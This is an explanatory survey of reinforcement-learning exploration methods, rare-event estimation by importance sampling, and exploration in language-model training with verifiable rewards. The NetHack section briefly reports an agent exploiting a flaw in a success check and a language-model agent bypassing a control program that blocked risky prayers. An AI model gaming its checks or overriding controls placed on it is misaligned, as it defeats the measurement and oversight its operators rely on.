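An agent can also measure unfamiliarity by how badly it predicts what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, call this curiosity. A neural network turns each image into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and a second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The bonus is the prediction error,

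$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\bigr\|^2$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ a scaling factor. As the agent gains experience of a place, the error there shrinks and the bonus becomes larger elsewhere. With no reward from the game at all, an agent trained on this bonus got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

But some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches. Pathak and colleagues use Jürgen Schmidhuber's example of a television showing white noise. The agent never gets better at predicting the next picture, so it can collect a bonus forever by watching the screen. This is called the "noisy TV" problem. A delivery robot might get stuck in the same way, watching a tree move in the wind. Counting images doesn't avoid the problem, because every picture of noise is new.

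Pathak and his co-authors address this by training the feature network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent took between them. The leaves on the tree don't help with that prediction, so the features can leave them out. This protects the agent less well if its own action causes the noise. If the robot can press a button that puts a random picture on a screen, the new picture is evidence that it pressed the button, so the features may well include the picture.

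In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvement in its predictions rather than for prediction error. Predictions of white noise never improve, so the agent would get no reward for watching the television. But improvement is difficult to measure, and Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it.

### Information gain

*VIME* (2016), short for variational information maximizing exploration, uses a related quantity. Its agent has a probability distribution over the parameters $\theta$ of its model of the environment, and the bonus is the amount by which a new observation changes that distribution. As *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) explains, this rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about how the environment works. In symbols,

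$$r^i_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\bigr]$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

A coin example shows why this avoids the noisy TV. Suppose the agent starts with no idea how often the coin lands heads and describes its uncertainty with the beta distribution used for Thompson sampling. The first toss gives an information gain of 0.19. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the agent has learned that the coin is fair, so the next toss gives only 0.005, even though its outcome is as hard to predict as the first.

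Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network with many parameters, so VIME approximates it. Information gain may also shrink too fast. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a density model, information gain is at most $1/\hat N$. They combine this with Kolter and Ng's earlier theorem that no bonus shrinking as fast as $1/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. The pseudo-count bonus shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$.

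### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a cheaper way round the noisy TV. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat f$ learns to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent sees, and the bonus is its error:

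$$r^i_t = \bigl\|\hat f(s_t) - f(s_t)\bigr\|^2$$

The target's output has no meaning in itself, but the predictor matches it well only on images similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar image. The output also depends only on the current image, so the agent gains nothing from situations where the next image is random.

To test how much this matters, the researchers changed only the prediction task. One agent got the RND bonus, and another got a bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features. The games sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one ("sticky actions"). In Montezuma's Revenge, the second agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without any bonus and 8,152 for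 RND. The human average is 4,753.

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, after 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. RND scored −3 in Pitfall. Burda and colleagues point out that RND handles short-term decisions well but not long-term plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, even though opening other doors would bring an immediate reward. The agent did this only rarely, by luck.

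After an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped between laser gates. The researchers suggest that such moments still look novel because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience. In a game, the agent loses a life this way, but a delivery robot with the same bonus might keep returning to the edge of the canal.

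*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses of RND: the random network needs careful initialisation, and the bonus fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a normal distribution.

### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

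A fading novelty bonus is a problem even when the agent really has become familiar with the states it visits. Once the first ten rooms of a game are familiar, they no longer attract the agent, but it has to go through them to reach the eleventh. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines two measures of novelty. One compares the current image with what the agent has seen in this episode, and resets when the next episode begins. The other compares it with everything the agent has ever seen.

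For novelty within the episode, the agent stores the features of each image in a memory that it empties at the start of every episode. The features come from the same kind of network that Pathak and colleagues used. The bonus is approximately

$$r^{\text{episodic}}_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K\bigl(f(x_t), f_i\bigr)} + c}$$

where $f(x_t)$ are the current features, the sum runs over the most similar entries $f_i$ in memory, and $K$ is close to 1 for a near match and close to 0 otherwise. The sum is thus a soft count of visits during this episode, and $c$ is a small constant. The complete bonus is

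$$r^i_t = r^{\text{episodic}}_t \cdot \min\bigl\{\max\{\alpha_t, 1\}, 5\bigr\}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the RND error on a scale that puts the average at 1. Lifetime novelty can make the bonus up to five times larger but can never reduce it, so the agent always has a reason to go back through familiar rooms.

The researchers tested the features in mazes whose walls changed colour at random on every step, a version of the noisy-TV problem. An agent with these features explored each maze branch by branch. RND did not, because it could keep seeing new images just by moving between two squares. Its fixed target stops it from being distracted by transitions that are merely hard to predict, but images that never repeat still distract it.

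A bonus that never fades would keep distracting the agent from the task. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights $\beta$ from 0 to 0.3. The policy with $\beta = 0$ pursues only the task reward but benefits from what the others discover. After 35 billion frames, it scored 10,400 in Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 in Pitfall, where Never Give Up crossed 14 rooms before it received its first reward. A comparison agent with only the RND bonus did equally well in Montezuma's Revenge but scored about zero in Pitfall, so the evidence that rewarding novelty within the episode helps comes mainly from Pitfall.

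Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a bandit algorithm that chooses which of the 32 policies to run in each episode. This version of UCB uses only recent episodes, because the returns change as the policies learn. They also used separate networks for the task reward and the bonus, which can conflict. In a small test room where picking up a coin ended the episode, the most exploratory policy earned more by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the benchmark. It passed that score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but the skiing game took 78 billion, or about 41 years of play.

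### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods fail for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment means the agent loses track of places worth exploring further. Suppose it explores half of the left-hand corridor in one episode and goes right in the next. By the time it has finished on the right, it has used up the bonus in the first half of the left-hand corridor, so it has no incentive to return and never reaches the second half.

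Derailment occurs when exploration stops the agent from getting back to a promising place. If the agent needs 100 exact moves to return and random exploration disrupts each with probability 0.05, it arrives only 0.6 percent of the time.

Go-Explore deals with detachment by grouping similar states into cells and keeping an archive of the best route found so far to each cell. When the program has no knowledge of the game, it uses a shrunken grey version of the screen as the cell. It repeatedly picks a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited, and returns there without exploring on the way, which prevents derailment. It then explores by taking 100 random actions, which tend to repeat so that it moves in a consistent direction. It adds every new cell to the archive and replaces an old route if it finds a better one. On the lock with 20 positions, a program that returned to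 its furthest position after every wrong press would need about 40 random presses on average, compared with 2.1 million for pure random play.

The method depends on being able to return to earlier states. In a simulator, the program can do this quickly by saving and restoring states, but this produces fixed lists of actions that may fail if anything in the game changes. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a second phase, in which a policy learns from these lists as demonstrations while the game randomly repeats some actions.

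A robot on a real street cannot restore an earlier state, so it needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a target cell as an extra input and learns to travel there. One such policy learned to follow the stored route cell by cell, with a small reward for each cell it reached. Travelling takes time, but a policy that already knows how to move can also explore better than random actions. This one eventually discovered over four times as many new cells.

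They also tested the version with saved states on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only when it succeeded. PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames, and PPO with a count-based bonus never earned one in two billion, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 runs ended with a reliable policy.

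### The Atari scores

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Training frames per game | Special help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | | |
| Pseudo-counts (2016) | 6,600 in one run | not reported | 100 million | none |
| RND (2018) | 8,152 | −3 | 1.97 billion | none |
| Never Give Up (2020) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 35 billion | none |
| Agent57 (2020) | 9,352 | 18,756 | more than 5 billion | none |
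| Go-Explore, screen only (2020) | 43,791 | 6,954 | ten searches of 2 billion, then 10 billion | saved states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge (2020) | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | ten searches of 1 billion, then 10 billion (15 billion for Pitfall) | saved states; position and room, plus level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge |

Knowledge of the game made far more difference than any choice of bonus. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the player's position, room, level and keys, the score in Montezuma's Revenge rose about fortyfold and passed the human record of 1.2 million. The goal-conditioned version, which used the same knowledge but no saved states, scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. The rows also differ in test conditions, since Never Give Up and Agent57 played without sticky actions, which makes the games easier.

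*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared exploration bonuses by adding pseudo-counts, curiosity or RND to the same agent, Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames with sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses beat epsilon-greedy, but RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. Both averaged close to 5,000 points. In six other games considered hard to explore, epsilon-greedy did about as well as any bonus, and in Gravitar it did clearly better. Across 60 games, the bonuses raised some scores and lowered others by about as much.

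Neither tuning the bonuses on easier games nor training for a billion frames changed this. Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that better learning algorithms may account for much of the apparent progress in exploration. They tested RND without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it, so the result applies to the bonus itself and not the complete system.

Agent57's results also suggest that most Atari games don't require a novelty bonus. An agent with the same bandit algorithm but no bonus beat the human score on 54 of the 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. Laidlaw and colleagues found that random play already reveals which actions are good in most Atari games. In those games, a bonus mostly hinders learning.

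### NetHack and Craftax

Newer tests make it harder to succeed by memorising a map. NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, so an archive of rooms from one game is of little use in the next. Craftax combines ideas from NetHack with gathering materials and making tools, and has nine floors of increasingly difficult enemies.

Even basic survival in NetHack takes some exploration. To avoid starving, an agent has to choose "eat" and then press the key for an item. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) follows earlier work in removing this obstacle by having the program pick a valid item at random after the agent chooses "eat".

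The choice of reward also affects how an agent explores. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes NetHack as unsolved and points out that an agent can raise its score forever without leaving the first level. Its agent trains instead on a "scout" reward for exploring the map, which makes exploration the task itself. Even a well-chosen reward can go wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent achieved a record 40 percent success rate at finding a character called the Oracle by exploiting a flaw in the success check.

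In Craftax, the best agent averaged only 18 percent of the maximum reward, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025). *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) then tested RePPO, a variant of PPO that explores without a bonus. After a billion steps, RePPO beat PPO agents that had no bonuses and was competitive with PPO and RND agents that did. RND did worse without an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random.

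Novelty bonuses are more clearly useful when the task gives no reward. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) tested this in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version of the game. Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, and the hardest is collecting a diamond. The paper's method, C-TeC, unlocked more achievements than RND, curiosity or a later bonus called E3B.

These results do not show which method is best overall. The Craftax experiments use different versions of the game, with and without task rewards, and NetHack researchers differ in whether they measure score, map exploration or progress towards winning. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports both score and progress, because expert players can win with a low score.

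Several of the 2026 NetHack studies use language models, which can start with knowledge that other agents have to discover. *PRO-LONG* (2026) tells the model to look for the stairs down and explains how to engrave "Elbereth", a word that frightens monsters. This written game knowledge gives the model a head start, much as room numbers and coordinates did for Go-Explore.

A language model can also write down what it learns and use it in later games. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives an example with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 playing NetHack, where prayer heals a character only if it is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently. The agent had a control program that refused risky prayers, but at its first checkpoint it bypassed the program, prayed and died with a score of 576. It then gained a written rule to pray only through the program. At the tenth checkpoint it waited until the program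 allowed a prayer, recovered fully and scored 25,822. Both scores come from single games, and later agents still sometimes bypassed the program and died while praying.

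## How can an agent learn about rare events that it does not control?

To learn about chance events, such as a server failure or a sudden surge in demand, an agent has to wait for them or practise in a simulator that produces them more often. Novelty bonuses and archives cannot make these events happen sooner.

Suppose the delivery robot's brakes fail on one trip in 10,000, and the resulting crash is as bad as 1,000 late parcels. If an event has probability $p$ per trial, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/p$, so the robot needs about 30,000 trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one brake failure.

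Measuring how often the brakes fail takes far longer. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of trials needed for a relative error of $\epsilon_{\text{rel}}$ as

$$N > \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon_{\text{rel}}^2}$$

The robot needs a million trips to reduce the error to 10 percent. If the event had a probability of one in a billion, the robot would need 100 billion trips.

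With less data, the robot can easily make the wrong choice. Suppose one parcel in five is late on ordinary trips, which costs 0.2 per trip on average. Brake failures add another 0.1, for a total of 0.3. After 1,000 trips, there is a 90 percent chance that the robot has seen no failure, in which case it estimates the cost at about 0.2. If it has seen one failure, its estimate is about 1.2. A second set of brakes that prevents these crashes would save 0.1 per trip on average, but nine times out of ten the robot would estimate from its data that the brakes save nothing and aren't worth buying.

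### Importance sampling

In a simulator, engineers can make the brakes fail on one trip in ten. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each result by a weight, the true probability of what happened divided by its simulated probability:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{true probability}}{\text{simulated probability}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the cost of trip $i$. A trip with a brake failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, and any other trip has a weight of 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. For example, 1,000 simulated trips might include 100 failures and 180 late parcels. The failures contribute 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 and the late parcels contribute 180 × 1.11 ≈ 200. The average is 300/1,000 = 0.3 per trip, which is correct.

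The estimate is right on average for any simulated failure rate between 0 and 1, but its accuracy depends heavily on that rate:

| Simulated failure rate | Standard error after 1,000 trips | Trips needed for a 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (the true rate) | 0.32 | 111,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.015 | 258 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.018 | 367 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.45 | 222,000 |

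If one simulated trip in ten has a failure, the simulator needs about 430 times fewer trips than at the true rate. If nearly every trip ends in a crash, the estimate is worse than without importance sampling. The few ordinary trips then have weights of about 1,000, so one more or one fewer late parcel changes the estimate a great deal.

### Adjusting the failure rate during learning

The best simulated rate depends on the costs the agent is trying to learn, so engineers can't calculate it in advance. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, designed an algorithm that adjusts the rate as it learns. They split the transition probabilities of an MDP into two parts:

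$$P(s,a,s') = \bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)\, f(s,a,s') + p(s)\, g(s,s')$$

The function $f$ describes normal operation, and $g$ describes what follows a rare event, which occurs in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$ regardless of what the agent does. The algorithm needs the value of $p(s)$ and a simulator in which it can replace $p(s)$ with another rate, $q(s)$, but $f$ and $g$ can be unknown.

The algorithm estimates the value of a fixed policy. After each step it makes the update

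$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\bigl[\,w\,\bigl(r + \gamma V(s')\bigr) - V(s)\,\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $w$ is $p(s)/q(s)$ after a rare event and $(1-p(s))/(1-q(s))$ otherwise. It also keeps a running estimate of how much rare events contribute to the value of each state, $T(s)$, and how much normal events contribute, $U(s)$. It then sets

$$q(s) = \frac{|T(s)|}{|T(s)|+|U(s)|}$$

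and keeps the result away from 0 and 1 so that both kinds of event continue to occur. In the brake example, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.2, so the simulated failure rate would be one in three. The robot would then need 267 trips for a 10 percent error, compared with 233 at the best possible rate.

Frank and his co-authors tried this on a simulated telecommunications network that connected ten North American cities with nine links, the minimum possible, so any broken link cut the network in two. Undelivered traffic incurred large penalties. Each link's true failure rate was about once in four years, but the algorithm settled on a rate of about once in 54 days. Its value estimate converged quickly, whereas ordinary learning at the true rate needed much longer runs to reach the same value.

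The operator learns from this what a network without spare links will cost, but not which network to build. *FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to learn a policy. Its problem comes from edge computing, in which small servers run applications for nearby users. As a user moves, the agent decides which server runs the user's application and where to keep a backup, if anywhere. Moving and storing data has a cost, but a server failure without a backup on another server costs far more.

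FIRE applies the same weights to Q-learning, and Siew and colleagues prove that the resulting algorithm converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. In a simulation with nine locations, servers failed with probability 0.01 per time step, and a failure without a backup carried a penalty of 15,000. In one state, the agent learned a value of −75 for having no backup, −81 for placing a backup on the same server as the application, and −15 for placing it on one of the other servers.

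In Siew and colleagues' tests, FIRE had a lower average cost than Q-learning at the true failure rate, even though it spent more on backups when nothing went wrong. They report that the ordinary learners ended up with uniform or random policies, so poor training may explain part of the difference. In theory, ordinary Q-learning would also find the best policy with enough data.

### Failures that build up over many steps

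A brake failure is a single event with a known probability, but many accidents result from a series of small disturbances. The weight of a simulated run is then the product of the weights at every step, and such products can vary enormously. If the squared weight averages 1.1 at each of 100 independent steps, the squared weight of the run averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that limiting the weight at each step does not limit the product. Its method instead smooths the weights while the sampler is learning.

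The sampler has to choose which disturbances to make more likely, and in which states. Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, show that this is itself a form of reinforcement learning. Corso and colleagues treat the system under test as part of the environment and train a second agent to choose the disturbances. For a self-driving car, these might be a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. When the disturbances fully determine what happens next, the ideal sampler chooses disturbance $a$ in state $s$ with probability

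$$q^*(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its natural probability, $V(s)$ is the probability of an eventual failure from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability after the disturbance. If a gust of wind has a natural probability of 0.02 and makes a failure ten times as likely, the sampler should produce it with probability 0.2.

The sampler can't learn from failures that never occur in its runs, so Corso and his co-authors start with a looser definition of failure and tighten it as the sampler improves. At each stage, they set the definition so that a fixed share of the runs counts as failures.

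The method was tested on a controller that balances a pendulum upright. In one version, random pushes made the pendulum fall in about one run in 51,000. Estimates from 50,000 ordinary simulation runs were off by 103 percent on average. A single learned sampler did better, but it usually found only one of the two directions in which the pendulum could fall, so its estimates were consistently about half the true value. With two samplers, each could specialise in one direction, and the average error fell to 10 percent. The reference value came from five million ordinary runs with about 100 failures, so it was also uncertain by about 10 percent. The method failed in early trials with many disturbances at each step.

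### The search for rare crashes

Average drivers in the United States crash about once in 500,000 miles, so testing a self-driving car in ordinary traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. The rest of the time, they followed behaviour learned from recordings of real traffic.

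Most steps in a drive give the sampler no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed these steps from the training data and joined the remaining critical steps together. In one experiment, in which the surrounding vehicles were trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 percent of all steps. PPO learned the task from the remaining steps but made no progress when it trained on the full data.

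For the actual safety test, they rewarded the sampler for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. On a simulated two-lane highway, the crash rate rose from about 1 in 6 million 400-metre drives to 1 in 300. The tests reached the same precision with an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of drives fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. At a simulated roundabout modelled on one in Germany, the number of tests fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. They also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

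### Newer samplers

Unequal weights remain the main difficulty in more recent work. In *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, Zhao and Chen (2025) avoid multiplying weights over long runs. Their example is two service stations in series, where jobs occasionally pile up. They simulate a busier system and weight each state by the ratio of how often the real system would be in it to how often the simulated one is. A neural network learns this ratio from the simulation. Zhao and Chen report smaller errors than with the classic method.

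Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. The randomness here comes from the model's own choice of words and not from its environment, but the statistical problem is the same. For an event with true probability $\mu$ that makes up a share $r$ of the sampler's output, they write the variance of the estimate as

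$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

The first term shrinks as the event becomes more common in the sample. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the sampler has increased the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. A sampler that makes the pendulum fall very often, but nearly always to the left, does well on the first term and badly on the second.

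Yang and colleagues use a modified copy of the language model as the sampler. They train it to make the event more likely while penalising departures from the original model. They checked the estimates on events whose probability they could calculate another way, such as the appearance of a particular word fragment. For fragments with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small, older model, 95 percent of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples' weights can look stable even when the sampler has missed an important way the event can happen.

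### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Importance sampling improves an estimate of the average cost, but an operator may care more about disasters than the average suggests. A common alternative objective is conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a random cost $L$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-c,\,0)\bigr] \right\}$$

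The best $c$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess above it.

The worst 1 percent of the robot's trips are the 0.01 percent in which the brakes fail and another 0.99 percent in which the parcel is late. CVaR is therefore (0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.0099 × 1)/0.01, or about 11. If the second set of brakes costs 0.15 per trip, it raises the average cost from 0.3 to 0.35, so an agent that minimises the average rejects it. But it lowers CVaR from about 11 to 1.15, so an agent that minimises CVaR accepts it.

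CVaR makes the shortage of data worse because it counts only the worst trips. Out of 1,000 trips, it uses the ten with the highest cost, and nine times out of ten none of those is a brake failure. At the true failure rate, the robot needs about 111,000 trips to estimate its average cost to within 10 percent, but about 826,000 to estimate its CVaR as precisely. Importance sampling helps here too. If the simulated brakes fail on one trip in ten, about 750 trips are enough. Improvements that affect only the other 99 percent of trips don't change CVaR. If the robot learns on the street, it still has to crash to find out the cost of a crash, unless separate constraints limit the harm it can do while learning.

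### What the simulator leaves out

No weight can correct for an event that never happens in the simulator. If the simulated brakes cannot fail, the robot's estimate settles at 0.2 instead of 0.3, and more trips only make the estimate look more reliable. The simulator must also model the consequences accurately, since the robot learns how bad a crash is from simulated crashes.

The true probability matters just as much. If the brakes really fail once in 1,000 trips but engineers enter one in 10,000, the estimated harm from failures will be ten times too low however long the simulation runs. Frank and colleagues assume that this probability is known and expect it to be difficult to learn from data in practice. Feng and colleagues call their crash estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates match their simulation of ordinary traffic on average. If that simulation leaves out a kind of behaviour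 that causes crashes on real roads, the estimates will leave out those crashes too.

Engineers therefore still need evidence from outside the simulator. After $n$ trips without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. With 100 robots each making ten trips a day, they would need a month without a brake failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000 trips.

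## How do language models find rare correct answers in training?

A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem can be as rare in a language model's output as a brake failure is in the robot's trips. But the model writes the answers itself, so training can change how often the correct one appears, often making it more common and sometimes rarer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as an MDP in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token to the end of the text fully determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy, which is the model itself.

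RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it runs tests. A correct attempt usually earns a reward of 1 and any other attempt earns 0, so a hard problem resembles the combination lock. RLVR starts from a base model, which has already learned from a great deal of text.

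### When every attempt fails

Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon_0}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

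If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The gradient for that question, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model, is then zero as well.

With a success rate of $p$, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

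$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a problem correctly in 0.1 percent of attempts, a group of 8 attempts contains a correct answer about 0.8 percent of the time, a group of 64 about 6 percent and a group of 1,024 about 64 percent. A 95 percent chance of at least one correct answer requires about 3,000 attempts.

A correct answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, whatever the group size. But 128 groups of eight may be spread over 128 training steps, and training on other questions changes the model in the meantime. If those changes lower the success rate, the model may never produce a correct answer.

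Many training problems are this hard for small models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a standard set of about 17,000. The model found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (October 2026) still lists the missing signal as a fundamental limitation of RLVR.

### How training forgets rare solutions

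Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. In entropy collapse, the policy narrows during training until its attempts are nearly all alike. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) attributes this to rapid early convergence, which makes the model overconfident.

Suppose a correct solution needs three unusual steps, and the model takes each with probability 0.1. The solution appears about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on other questions cuts each probability to 0.03, it appears about once in 37,000 attempts, and even a group of 1,024 attempts has less than a 3 percent chance of containing it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* reports that a loss of diversity on solved problems does carry over to unsolved ones.

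A rare solution can also lose out to a common solution of the same problem. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 49 percent of its attempts and with a symmetry argument in 1 percent. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing the rare solution:

$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

Here $\mu$ is the total success rate, 0.5, and $\tau$ is the rate of the rare solution, 0.01. The result is 49 percent for groups of two, because half of those groups are entirely correct or entirely incorrect and have no effect. It rises to 92 percent for groups of eight, then falls to 72 percent for groups of 32 and 8 percent for groups of 256, because most groups of 256 include the symmetry argument. In the groups that miss it, training favours coordinates. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the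 symmetry argument can become rarer even while the model gets better at the problem.

Researchers detect such losses with pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and 0.01 percent. Pass@1 then rises from 26 to 48 percent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 51 percent.

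Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO multiplies each advantage by $(1 - X/G)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of correct attempts in a group of $G$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven correct attempts out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one gets 0.94. Questions that the model already answers well therefore change it less. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, ordinary GRPO with groups of eight cut pass@256 from 70.7 to 55.9 percent, and F-GRPO recovered only half of that loss, reaching 63.3 percent.

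Plyusov and colleagues also trained a model on mazes with only one accepted path each. Pass@256 under GRPO still declined during training, even though no alternative solution could replace the accepted path. So a model can also lose the ability to solve some problems while it improves on others.

### Why entropy is a poor gauge

Engineers often monitor entropy to see whether a model is still exploring. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show that it can stay stable while the model's reasoning stops depending on the question. They split the total variety of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts,

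$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

where $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning for a given question $X$, and $I(X;Z)$ is how much the reasoning reveals about which question the model was answering. Suppose there are eight equally common questions and the model has 16 equally likely lines of reasoning for each. If all 128 are different, $H(Z \mid X)$ is 4 bits and $I(X;Z)$ is 3 bits. If the model uses the same 16 for every question, $H(Z \mid X)$ is still 4 bits but $I(X;Z)$ is zero. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

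One test for template reasoning computes how likely the model would have been to write a piece of reasoning in response to each question in the batch. If the question that actually prompted the reasoning scores highest no more often than chance, the reasoning is a template. In experiments, this measure fell well before the success rate did. Its best version had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with the success rate across training runs, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

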